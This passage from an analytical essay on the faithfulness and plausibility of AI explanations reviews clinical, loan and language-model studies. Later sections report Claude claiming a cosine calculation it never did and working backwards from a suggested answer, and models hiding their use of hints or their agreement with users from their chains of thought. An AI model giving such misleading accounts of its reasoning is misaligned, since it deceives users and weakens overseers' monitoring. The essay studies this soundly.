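The effect of plausibility on trust can also be small. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* compared the features that clinicians and an AI system gave as reasons for their diagnoses. Across 871 images on which the clinician and the AI had agreed about the diagnosis, clinicians trusted the AI slightly more when its reasons overlapped with theirs, but the correlation was only 0.087. Agreement about the diagnosis alone can't explain this result, because the analysis excluded images on which they disagreed.

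A 2026 study of cancer staging, *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, suggests a stronger effect, though its evidence comes from interviews. The explanation that most resembled clinical reasoning produced the strongest trust. Another format was less useful for understanding how the system had reached a stage, but it let radiologists check individual lesions and find errors there. Their confidence rose when the explanation matched what they saw and fell when it exposed a mistake. Developers would want explanations to affect confidence this way, but the effect depended on radiologists being able to compare the explanation with the scan.

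### Advice from language models

*LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes a 2026 experiment in which Spitzer and colleagues gave radiologists advice from a language model in several formats. The radiologists performed best with step-by-step reasoning, which also helped them judge when to rely on the advice. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when the model presented a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain the findings.

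The differential diagnosis, the format more familiar to doctors, was the riskier one. Familiarity isn't the same as plausibility, but the result gives reason to doubt that advice is safer when it looks like a doctor wrote it, or that all persuasive-looking prose has the same effect. Step-by-step reasoning may have given the radiologists something they could check against the image.

*LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues, 2024) uses "adversarial helpfulness" to describe explanations that make a wrong answer look right. The researchers chose the second-best answer to each of 500 common-sense questions and told language models to convince an audience that it was definitely correct. Paid raters gave each answer a score of 1, 3 or 5 for how convincing it was, both before and after reading the explanation.

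With explanations by GPT-4, the average rose from 2.96 to 3.53. The increases were much smaller for Claude (3.66 to 3.72) and GPT-3.5 (3.74 to 3.84), though all three were statistically significant. Before the raters had read anything by a model, the three averages should have been about the same, but they differed by up to 0.78. That is more than the effect of even GPT-4's explanations, so the raters or the way they used the scale must have varied a good deal.

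The answers also weren't very wrong. For the question "What does the government sometimes have too much of?", a model had to argue for "trouble". The dataset counts that as incorrect, but a reader who is convinced by the argument hasn't made much of a mistake. The researchers deliberately chose such answers and avoided questions where a model would have had to contradict the facts.

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, used a better design, with right and wrong answers and arguments on both sides. They took 100 common-sense questions and had GPT-4o write one argument for and one against each answer. Raters saw an answer with the argument for it, the argument against it, or both, and scored it from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The comparison was with ratings that other people had given the same answers in an earlier study, without any arguments. The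 averages for the 50 questions about social situations were:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| No argument | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| Argument for the answer | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Argument against the answer | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Both arguments | 3.4 | 2.4 |

GPT-4o's argument for a wrong answer raised that answer's rating by about half a point, still well below the right answer's. Its arguments against right answers did much more harm, lowering their ratings by 1.4 points. Raters who saw only the argument against a right answer scored it about the same as other raters scored a wrong answer after seeing only the argument for it. A one-sided adviser could therefore make a right and a wrong answer look about equally likely. Showing both arguments removed nearly all of the wrong answers' gain but still lowered the ratings of right answers.

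Surprisingly, right answers also got lower ratings when raters saw arguments for them. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people doubt that it is obvious. Another possibility is that the new raters were harsher than those in the earlier study, since right answers got lower ratings in every condition. The comparison between arguments for and against an answer doesn't depend on the earlier raters, and it shows a difference of about one point for both right and wrong answers.

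### Would readers notice a wrong answer?

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) used exam-style questions on subjects such as medicine, business and mathematics, rather than common-sense questions. They showed 205 people 40 questions each, with an AI's answer and explanation for every question. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. A language model was told which answer to defend and what style to use, and wrote the explanations accordingly. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and chose the main reason for their rating, such as the explanation or their own knowledge.

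| Main reason for the rating | Share of wrong answers | Average trust in wrong answers | Share of right answers | Average trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 65.0% | 4.53 | 64.5% | 4.59 |
| Their own knowledge | 19.9% | 4.47 | 24.6% | 5.76 |

When people relied on the AI's explanation, they trusted its wrong answers almost exactly as much as its right ones. Fan and colleagues conclude that people who rely on explanations can't detect errors when the explanation is persuasive.

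That is probably true of many readers, but the analysis exaggerates it. Participants chose their reasons after seeing the answer, so those who spotted a mistake would tend to credit their own knowledge. This would leave the group that relied on the explanation disproportionately made up of people who hadn't noticed anything wrong. Across the two groups in the table combined, participants trusted wrong answers slightly less than right ones, with averages of about 4.5 and 4.9. They also trusted wrong answers to easy questions about one point less than wrong answers to hard ones.

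The participants didn't have to answer the questions or act on the AI's advice, so the study measured trust rather than decisions. The average of 4.5 is only slightly above the middle of the scale. Because every answer came with an explanation, we also don't know how much people would have trusted the wrong answers without one. An implausible explanation might have earned less trust than no explanation, or answers without explanations might also have averaged 4.5.

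The differences between styles are more informative about plausibility. Explanations of wrong answers did best when they resembled expert writing, with citations or statistics and a neutral tone. Flattery and sympathy generally did worse. In the most successful combination of styles, wrong answers scored 0.91 points higher than right ones. That figure may be partly due to luck, because there were 126 possible combinations and only about 50 ratings of wrong answers for each. The general pattern is more believable, and it is unwelcome for developers because they would want explanations of right answers to have the same features.

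*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites the work of Ajwani, Palta and Fan as evidence about self-explanations, in which a language model says why it gave its answer. But in these experiments, researchers chose the answers and told the models to argue for them. The results show that language models can argue well for wrong answers, which is a real danger, but they leave open whether a model's account of its own decision misleads people in the same way.

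### Is plausible and unfaithful the worst combination?

Jacovi and Goldberg suggested that an unfaithful explanation may do most harm when it is plausible. The bail experiment supports part of this claim, since students trusted a bad model when plausible rules hid its flaws. It doesn't show that a plausible but unfaithful explanation is worse than a plausible and faithful explanation of a wrong decision, because no student saw an explanation that was both plausible and faithful. The clinical and language model experiments didn't vary faithfulness separately from plausibility.

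A better test could use a loan model whose rules the researchers know. Suppose it rejects some applicants mainly for low income and others mainly for their postcode. For each rejection, the researchers would show a loan officer one of these two reasons, chosen at random.

| Model's main reason | Reason the officer sees | Faithful? | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | "Low income" | Yes | Yes |
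| Income | "Postcode" | No | No |
| Postcode | "Low income" | No | Yes |
| Postcode | "Postcode" | Yes | No |

Another group of officers would see the rejections with no explanation. To tell which rejections were wrong, the researchers would need files from applicants whose later repayments they knew. They would make wrong rejections equally common in each row. The applicants' incomes would also have to be similar across the rows, or the officers could guess from the files which explanations were false.

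In a single decision, a loan officer who reads "low income" sees the same words whether or not they are faithful, so if the files are otherwise alike, he will accept the rejection equally often in both cases. If he accepts 80% of rejections explained by "low income" and 50% of those explained by "postcode", then for every 100 wrong rejections, the more plausible explanation, "low income", leads him to deny 30 more applicants a loan, whether or not it is faithful.

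Faithfulness could matter if the model's bad reasons led to more mistakes than its good ones. Suppose 60 of every 100 postcode-based rejections are wrong. If the explanation falsely cites "low income" instead of "postcode", the officer accepts another 30 of these rejections, of which 18 are wrong and 12 are right, so he makes six more mistakes overall. If only 40 of the 100 were wrong, the false explanation would prevent six mistakes. An unfaithful explanation can therefore improve an officer's decisions if it persuades him to follow a model that is usually right for reasons he dislikes.

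The harm specific to unfaithful explanations would appear in what the officer does next, such as advising an applicant to earn more when the model rejected her for her postcode. So the researchers should ask officers to predict the model's decision when an applicant's postcode or income changes, to advise the applicant, and to say whether the bank should keep using the model.

They would also have to run the experiment long enough for officers to have a chance to notice a pattern. In this part, some officers would see only true reasons and others would see "low income" every time. After 40 rejections from the same three estates, an officer in the second group might start to doubt the stated reason, especially if some of the applicants were well paid.

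## Proposals to require both faithfulness and plausibility

Developers who want explanations that are both faithful and plausible can change the model so that it decides for reasons people accept, or keep the model and change only how they explain its decisions. Changing the explanation can make the true reason clearer or easier to believe, but it can't make a loan officer think that postcode is a fair reason. A bank that wants a faithful explanation the officer will accept therefore has to change the model.

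### Giving the model better reasons

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) proposed a way to require both faithfulness and plausibility. One of its examples is a hospital model that learned to associate asthma with low risk in patients with pneumonia. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but patients in the data with both conditions had done well because they had received better care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given patients with asthma low priority.

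In their method, people mark the inputs that the model shouldn't use, and training then minimizes

errors + λ₁ × (sensitivity to the marked inputs)² + λ₂ × (size of the model's weights)²

Sensitivity here is the gradient, or how much the model's output changes when an input changes very slightly. λ₁ sets how heavily the model is penalized for relying on the marked inputs, and the last term is a standard way to keep models simple.

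Ross and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, matching the network's accuracy on digits without squares. This is good evidence that the network had changed how it decided, because the researchers measured its answers rather than how sensible its explanations looked.

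Sign constraints, such as those Pazzani and colleagues used for dementia screening, are milder because they control only whether an input can raise or lower the output. Ross and colleagues suggest something similar as future work. In credit scoring, a lender could require that a higher income never lowers the score and that a missed payment never raises it. Such a constraint would have prevented the mistake about asthma. It wouldn't help with postcodes, because there is no correct direction for a postcode's effect.

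The charge of deception does not apply to changing the model, because the reader ends up with a true belief. If the bank's new model rejects an applicant because of her income, the loan officer correctly believes that her income was the reason. Jin, Li and Hamarneh make the same exception for gains in plausibility that come from changing the model alone.

The exception holds only if the explanations stay faithful during training. Gradients measure the effect of tiny changes, so they can miss an important factor. Suppose the bank describes each district by its default rate, and the model subtracts 48 points from the score of anyone whose district has a rate above 5%. If an applicant's district has a rate of 9%, a tiny change in the rate doesn't affect the score, so the gradient and the training penalty are both zero. The bank should therefore also test the new model by swapping applicants'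 postcodes and checking whether their scores change.

If the model can't use postcodes, it may also substitute the applicant's nearest branch, which contains much of the same information. "Nearest branch" would then be a faithful explanation of a model that still rejects people for where they live. The loan officer might not notice, just as the law students in the bail experiment didn't notice that a list without race could still be standing in for it.

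### When people's reasons are poor

Training a model on human reasons assumes that people know what the right reasons are. If people forbid the model from using something that predicts the outcome, it may lose accuracy. In another experiment, Ross and colleagues created small coloured images that a network could classify using either the corner pixels or the top-middle pixels. When they penalized use of the corners, the network switched to the top-middle pixels but needed more training images to do well. When they penalized both, it did no better than guessing. The researchers penalize use of the marked inputs instead of deleting them because people's marks may be imprecise.

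People may also mark too little of an input as their rationale. Researchers treat human rationales as a gold standard, but *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) points out that an explanation resembling one may still do badly on tests of whether it contains the information a model needs. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) still treats it as an open question whether human rationales are informative enough for a model to learn from.

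Prejudice is a more serious problem. Suppose the bank's loan officers distrust self-employed people and mark "self-employed" as a good reason to refuse a loan. A model trained on their marks may learn to refuse self-employed applicants who would have repaid. "Self-employed" would then be a faithful explanation, and the officers would find it convincing. Because it matches their own mistake, they would have less cause for suspicion than the old model's odd reasons gave them. To find the problem, the bank would have to compare the model's predictions with actual repayments, including those of some applicants it would normally have turned down.

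When nobody knows the right reasons in advance, Ross and colleagues suggest training a series of models, each penalized for relying on the inputs that mattered most to the earlier ones. An expert then chooses among models that are about equally accurate but decide for different reasons. With the grey squares, one extra round produced a model that no longer relied on them, although nobody had labelled them as misleading. Human judgment has a more modest role here, since the expert chooses between reasons that have already been shown to work.

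### Scoring both properties

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, collected seven datasets in which people had marked the text that justified the correct answer. This allowed researchers to compare explanation methods on the same material. The benchmark scores agreement with people and faithfulness separately, using two deletion tests for faithfulness:

comprehensiveness = confidence on the full text − confidence without the highlighted words

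sufficiency = confidence on the full text − confidence on the highlighted words alone

Suppose a model is 90% confident that a film review is negative. Without the highlighted words, its confidence drops to 35%, so comprehensiveness is 0.55. With only those words, its confidence drops to 80%, so sufficiency is 0.10. A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, even though the name "sufficiency" suggests that higher is better.

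DeYoung and colleagues compared attention with LIME, a method that makes many small changes to an input and fits a simple model to the results. Agreement with people measures how well a method ranks human-marked words above the others, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Dataset | Agreement with people (attention) | Agreement with people (LIME) | Comprehensiveness (attention) | Comprehensiveness (LIME) |
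|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.417 | 0.280 | 0.129 | 0.187 |
| Checking factual claims | 0.235 | 0.291 | 0.037 | 0.212 |
| Comparing pairs of sentences | 0.395 | 0.513 | 0.105 | 0.437 |

LIME did better than attention on both faithfulness tests in all seven datasets. Attention agreed better with people in five of them, including the film reviews, but LIME agreed better in the other two. So choosing the more faithful method only sometimes makes explanations less plausible.

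DeYoung and colleagues describe their ranking as a "results board" and don't favor any one measure. Researchers can therefore pick different winners from the same results, depending on whether they want plausible or faithful highlights.

### Training for both properties

Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2021), in *UNIREX*, trained systems for both properties at once. A task model makes the decision and an extractor highlights words. Training minimizes

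L = L_task + α_f × L_faith + α_p × L_plaus

L_task is the penalty for wrong answers. L_faith is lower when the model's confidence drops if the highlighted words are removed and holds if only those words are kept. L_plaus is lower when the highlights are closer to the words people marked. The weights α_f and α_p set how much L_faith and L_plaus count.

When the task model and the extractor are separate networks, L_plaus trains only the extractor, which learns to highlight the words people would highlight. L_faith trains only the task model, which learns to depend on the highlighted words, so UNIREX changes the model as well as the explanation.

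Chan and colleagues also trained task models to depend on words from other sources. On short extracts from film reviews, they got these results:

| Words the model learned to depend on | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words people marked | 0.232 | 0.249 | 93.8% |
| Words people didn't mark | 0.242 | 0.357 | 93.5% |
| Random words | 0.171 | 0.327 | 94.1% |
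| Words chosen by a method that examines the model | 0.292 | 0.171 | 93.0% |

The words people had rejected scored about as well on comprehensiveness as the words they had marked, but worse on sufficiency. The models were also about equally accurate. A good comprehensiveness score after this kind of training therefore doesn't show that the highlighted words are good reasons, because training can make a model depend on bad ones.

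On the same film reviews, adding the faithfulness term raised comprehensiveness from 0.142 to 0.319 but lowered accuracy from 94.9% to 93.8%. A larger extractor matched people's highlights slightly better but had worse sufficiency. Across five datasets, systems trained on all three terms had high plausibility, high accuracy and moderate faithfulness.

Chan and colleagues also ran a small user study, in which five people saw highlighted film reviews and guessed whether the model had called each one positive or negative. They were right 84% of the time with highlights from UNIREX, but only 41% of the time, worse than chance, with highlights from a rival system. Yet they were most confident with the rival's highlights. Those highlights scored high for overlap with human ones and pointed towards the correct label, but the rival's model had often predicted the other label, so the highlights misled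 people about what it did.

### Written explanations since 2025

ERASER and UNIREX deal with highlighted words, but newer systems often explain their decisions in sentences. *CAuSE* (2025) generates written explanations for classifiers that take more than one kind of input, such as images and text. The paper reports a trade-off between faithfulness and plausibility, because a classifier may not reason as people do. One competing method explained an answer with "the answer is in the sky above the clouds", which resembled the human explanation but omitted the classifier's prediction.

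The paper measures faithfulness by how often the explainer's predictions agree with the classifier's. That is a weak test, but the paper's account of the trade-off is sensible. It suggests that the conflict should shrink as a model's reasons become more like people's. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) discusses training language models that explain their own answers.

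Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025), in *LExT*, scored six language models on their explanations of medical answers. They combine plausibility P and faithfulness F into a single score:

T = (P + F)/2 − (P − F)²/(2(P + F)) = 2PF/(P + F)

T is the average of the plausibility and faithfulness scores minus a penalty for the gap between them, which equals their harmonic mean. On questions about pain management, Gemma had the highest plausibility of the six models (0.79) but a faithfulness of only 0.23, so its T is 0.36, compared with a plain average of 0.51. Llama 3 had a plausibility of 0.76 and a faithfulness of 0.58, for a T of 0.66.

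The penalty works as intended, but the scores that go into it are questionable. Half of P measures whether a model's explanations stay equally close to the reference when questions are repeated or reworded. Meditron often produced dialogue instead of answering, but it did so consistently, so its plausibility was still 0.66. One component of F is higher when a model changes its answer after receiving a reversed version of its explanation. A model that goes along with any text in its prompt would score well on this, whether or not its original explanation was faithful.

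### Averages and minimums

Suppose the bank has to choose between two explanation methods. Method X scores 0.9 for faithfulness and 0.3 for plausibility, while method Y scores 0.4 for faithfulness and 0.9 for plausibility.

| Rule | Method X | Method Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average | 0.60 | 0.65 | Y |
| Harmonic mean | 0.45 | 0.55 | Y |
| Faithfulness of at least 0.7 | Passes | Fails | X |
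| At least 0.5 on both | Fails | Fails | Neither |

An average lets good plausibility make up for poor faithfulness. That makes little sense for the loan officer, because being convincing doesn't make a false reason more accurate. The result is also sensitive to the weights, since X would rank first if faithfulness counted for more than about 55% of the average.

Chan and colleagues score methods by averaging faithfulness, plausibility and accuracy, weighted equally by default. They first rescale each measure so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1. If two methods had comprehensiveness scores of 0.30 and 0.32, their rescaled scores would be 0 and 1. Adding a third method with a score of 0.12 would change those to 0.9 and 1. A method's overall score can therefore rise a lot when a worse method is added to the comparison.

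The harmonic mean penalizes a large gap between faithfulness and plausibility equally, whichever score is lower. A method with a faithfulness of 0.9 and a plausibility of 0.4 would get 0.55, the same as Y. Anyone who thinks a convincing but false explanation is worse than a true but unconvincing one should therefore reject this rule.

A minimum for faithfulness fits that view better, and the bank could then choose the most understandable of the methods that pass. If it chose the most plausible one, Jin, Li and Hamarneh's objection about convincing explanations of wrong decisions would still apply. If the minimum applies to an average, a method could score 0.7 by being entirely faithful for 70% of applicants and entirely unfaithful for the rest, so the bank should also check individual explanations where it can.

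### Who sets the minimum?

A minimum of 0.7 also requires an agreed measure of faithfulness. Suppose a model is 90% confident that the review "Not a good film, and a little dull" is negative. One explanation method highlights "not" and another highlights "dull".

| Highlighted word | Confidence without it | Confidence with it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not" | 45% | 55% | 0.45 | 0.35 |
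| "Dull" | 80% | 85% | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Comprehensiveness gives a higher score to "not", because without it the review says the film is good. Sufficiency gives a higher score to "dull", because that word is negative by itself, so the two tests disagree even though both are working correctly.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that such tests give conflicting results because they check different interpretations of the same explanation. A highlighted word might mean that the decision depended on it, or that it was enough to produce the decision. For each of eight measures, they analyse which inputs it compares, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how it combines the results. They say that choosing between measures requires considering the explanation's form, the rules that govern it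 and its purpose.

They apply this to a method that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for explaining loan refusals. The method compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant. It switches the reference applicant's details to the real applicant's in every possible order and averages each factor's effect. The factors with the largest averages are given as the reasons for refusal.

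The choice of reference applicant can change those reasons. In our example, comparing the rejected applicant with an average one made "postcode" the main reason. Suppose the bank instead compares her with a very well-paid person from an average district. "Low income" now comes first, with a gap of 60 points to 48 for "postcode". The arithmetic is correct, but the bank has got its preferred reason by choosing whom to compare her with. Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the standard for approval, because the applicant needs to know where she fell short of it. The Wells Fargo method allows this, though its published illustration uses a more favourable profile.

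They also show how the method can leave out a useful reason. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method splits the 4 equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with room for two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. Yet if the figure for credit use was wrong, correcting it alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason, and the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

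Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem but create another. Suppose a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking treats neither factor as contributing to it. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how a lender should handle such interactions.

The proposals call for the choices behind a faithfulness measure to be published with a justification, but don't specify who should make those choices. A lender shouldn't make them alone, since it could try several references and keep the one that gives the least embarrassing reasons. A regulator or independent auditor could set the reference, the measure and the minimum score before anyone sees the results.

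### A scorecard for medical imaging

Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, propose a scorecard for explanations in medical devices. The researchers work at the US Food and Drug Administration. Their card describes the method, its intended use and its known failures, then reports four properties:

- Consistency is whether explanations stay similar after small changes to the image.
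- Plausibility is agreement with human annotations.
- Fidelity is their term for faithfulness.
- Usefulness is whether explanations help doctors do the task.

They tried out the first three on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion. They compared two heat-map methods, and Ablation CAM did better than Eigen CAM on both plausibility and fidelity. The heat maps also varied with the radiation dose and the rotation of the image, even though the model's accuracy stayed stable. A doctor who saw only one heat map per patient could not notice this variation.

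Reporting plausibility and faithfulness separately avoids the problems of a single score. But Lago and colleagues also want developers to test plausibility first, then faithfulness, and to bring in doctors only for methods that pass both tests. They argue that an implausible explanation may offer little insight even if it is faithful.

Testing plausibility first could screen out the most informative explanations. Lago and colleagues describe a flawed classifier that separates sick from healthy patients using patient information in the background of the image. A heat map that highlights this information has low plausibility and high fidelity. Under their procedure, it could fail the plausibility test before anyone tests its fidelity, and doctors would never see it. It would be better to test fidelity first. Developers who adopt the framework could make that change, because it leaves the pass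 marks to each application.

### What the law asks for

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that turns down an applicant to tell her the "principal reasons", and Regulation B sets out the details. Shanklin and colleagues quote the official interpretation, which requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". The lender also may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.

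"Low income" would break these rules in our example, because it leaves out the main factor. "Postcode" would be better, and the notice needn't explain how or why it counted against her. She should still be able to learn something from the notice, because these notices are partly meant to show people where their applications fell short.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees Regulation B, stated in a 2022 circular that the duty to give accurate reasons applied fully to complex algorithms. In 2025 it withdrew that circular and a related one from 2023. In 2026 it removed the regulation's "effects test", which concerned practices that unintentionally disadvantage a protected group. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the duty to give reasons and the official interpretation still stand. Lenders that use neural networks therefore still have to give accurate reasons, but with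 less explicit guidance.

European law puts more emphasis on intelligibility. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment (C-203/22). The court held that, under the General Data Protection Regulation, the customer could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the personal data, so the explanation had to be accurate. It also had to be concise and intelligible, and the court said that a complex formula wouldn't meet that standard. The court suggested that telling people how different data would have changed the result might be enough. The printout of every coefficient would therefore fail, while "with an average postcode you would have scored 619 and got the loan" would probably pass.

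Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. "Clear" means that people must be able to understand the explanation. "Meaningful" is vaguer, and a company might take it to mean that the explanation should seem reasonable to its reader. The article also seems to require accuracy, though it doesn't use the word, because a false reason doesn't explain the main elements of a decision.

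None of these rules requires an explanation to persuade anyone that the decision was right. The American rule even depends on some true reasons being hard to defend. According to Shanklin and colleagues, lawmakers expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to state the basis of their decisions. A bank that would be embarrassed to give "postcode" as the reason for a refusal therefore has an incentive to change its model.

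## Whether plausible language-model explanations are also faithful

The bank's scoring model can't explain its own decisions, so something or someone else has to. A language model, which generates text a word or so at a time, can both refuse the loan and write an explanation for the refusal.

This could make its explanations more faithful, since the network that made the decision may retain some information about how it did so. But its training works against this. A language model first learns to continue text that people wrote, including their explanations of their own decisions. Developers then usually adjust it to give answers that people rate highly. Neither stage compares an explanation with what the network computed. The model is in effect like the component that learned from the bank's old rejection letters, except that it learned from people's writing in general. Its explanations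 will therefore tend to be plausible even if no developer chose plausibility as a criterion.

A model can write a self-explanation after its answer, or it can first write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning text. A model can use text it has already written, so a chain of thought may be part of the process it seems to describe.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what happened inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku when it added 36 and 59. Claude gave the right answer, 95. When researchers asked how it had got there, it described the method children learn at school: 6 and 9 make 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

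The researchers used a tool that picks out patterns of activity inside the network and traces how they affect each other. It showed two calculations running in parallel:

- One estimated the size of the answer. A number near 36 plus a number near 60 gives something near 92.
- The other found only the last digit. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Neither calculation carries a 1.

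Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide. A teacher would give its explanation full marks. The explanation is right that the last digit comes from the 6 and the 9, but its account of the tens digit is false.

This finding comes from one sum on one model, and the tool captures only a fraction of the computation. But other models don't seem to add the way schoolchildren do either. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a kind of spiral, and proposed that the models add by manipulating those spirals.

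Claude's written working can also be faithful. On a problem that required the square root of 0.64, it wrote out its steps, and the tool showed it computing the square root of 64 along the way. Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Claude can't easily calculate. It wrote that it had done the calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When they suggested a final answer of 4, Claude worked backwards from it. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Claude gave the cosine as 0.8. When they suggested other answers, the cosine changed to fit, but the square root of 64 stayed at 8 whatever they suggested. From the written working alone, a reader would have had trouble telling which parts to believe.

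### Hints that explanations leave out

Few researchers can look inside a model in this much detail, so most tests of faithfulness use only its inputs and outputs. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) added a cue to a question to push the model towards a particular answer, then checked whether its explanation mentioned the cue. In such tests, the cue may be a set of worked examples that all have the same answer, or a remark that the user thinks the answer is A. According to *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025), the explanations in Turpin and colleagues' study hid the models' reliance on several biases, including a tendency to agree with the user.

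In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut a model's written reasoning short, corrupted it or replaced it with filler, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the text, but the text may still be true. For example, Claude can add 36 and 59 without writing anything down. If it had first written an accurate account of its two calculations, deleting that account probably wouldn't have changed the answer.

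In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the hint test to reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. They too found that models often used a hint without saying so. They still considered chains of thought useful for monitoring models for bad behaviour, but not reliable enough to use alone.

### Does leaving out a hint prove unfaithfulness?

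Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to how these tests are scored. In one version, a model that would normally answer B is given a hint that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If it switches to D, its chain of thought counts as faithful only if it mentions the hint. They argue that any explanation in words has to compress what the network did, so omitting the hint may only show that the explanation is incomplete.

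They first repeated the test on three small models, with three kinds of hint. At least 80% of the chains of thought failed in every setting. Nearly all failed when the hint was in the question's metadata or consisted of black squares beside an answer.

They then gave the failed chains two other tests. In the first, they replaced the whole chain with three dots, which changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one combination of model and hint. In the second, they made the model unlearn a single reasoning step. For one model, at least half of the chains they could test this way contained a step that affected the answer. So the text often affected the answer even though it didn't mention the hint.

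They also generated 128 chains of thought for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k attempts would mention the hint. With the professor's hint and 16 attempts, that chance rose to nearly 0.9 for one model but stayed below 0.5 for the other two. They take the rise as a sign that the explanations are incomplete rather than unfaithful, since more attempts wouldn't raise the chance for a truly unfaithful model.

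This seems too generous. Suppose a model mentions the professor in only 13% of its chains, and each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is

1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

A user normally sees one chain of thought, and 87% of the time it would not mention the professor. The result shows only that the model can mention the hint. Extra attempts made little difference for the metadata and the black squares, so this argument doesn't help much there.

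Their remaining evidence is that part of a hint's influence passes through the chain of thought even when the chain doesn't mention it. The hint changes what the model writes, which then changes the answer. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the model always settles on an answer first and adds the reasoning afterwards. But reasoning that affects the answer can still mislead the reader. Suppose a language model at the bank reads an applicant's postcode, writes three sentences about her modest income as a result, and refuses the loan because of those sentences. They don't mention the postcode, but with a different one the model would have written about her steady job instead.

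Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission doesn't make the rest of an explanation false. But the test only counts cases in which the hint changed the answer, so the chain of thought has left out something that made the difference. Calling such an explanation incomplete is accurate but a weak defence, because the same could be said of an explanation that cites the applicant's income and leaves out the postcode that changed the decision.

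### Does plausibility predict faithfulness?

None of these tests measured how plausible the explanations were. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2024) measured both the plausibility and the faithfulness of explanations from six versions of Gemma 2, a family of Google models.

To measure faithfulness, they used activation patching. They ran the model on a question, then changed a few words so that a different answer became correct and ran it again. Next they copied one piece of the network's internal state from the first run into the second. If that largely restored the original answer, that piece mattered. Repeating this for each word position and layer gives a map of what influenced the answer. They made a similar map for the explanation, and their score is the cosine similarity of the two maps, which is 1 if the patterns match and about 0 if they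 are unrelated.

OpenAI's GPT-4o rated how plausible the explanations were. Models with more plausible explanations also had higher faithfulness scores on both tasks checked. The researchers advise caution because the sample was small.

There is a further reason for caution. These were the results on the task with the stronger correlation, in which models had to spot statements that defy common sense:

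| Version of Gemma 2 | Accuracy | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 52% | −0.06 |
| 2B, chat | 69% | 0.44 |
| 9B | 68% | 0.24 |
| 9B, chat | 91% | 0.40 |
| 27B | 86% | 0.39 |
| 27B, chat | 95% | 0.51 |

The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, and developers trained the chat versions further to follow instructions. Among these models, accuracy alone has a correlation of about 0.85 with the faithfulness score, or about 0.62 without the smallest model. Better models may do everything better, including writing explanations that GPT-4o rates highly. Rich hospitals may have both better food and better surgery, but a patient who gets a good meal can't conclude that his own operation went well. Likewise, a correlation across models doesn't show that the more plausible of two explanations by the same model is more likely to be faithful.

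The measures are also imperfect. One of the six questions GPT-4o was asked was whether the explanation accurately reflected the model's decision-making, which GPT-4o had no way to determine. And the same parts of the network can influence both an answer and its explanation even if the explanation is false.

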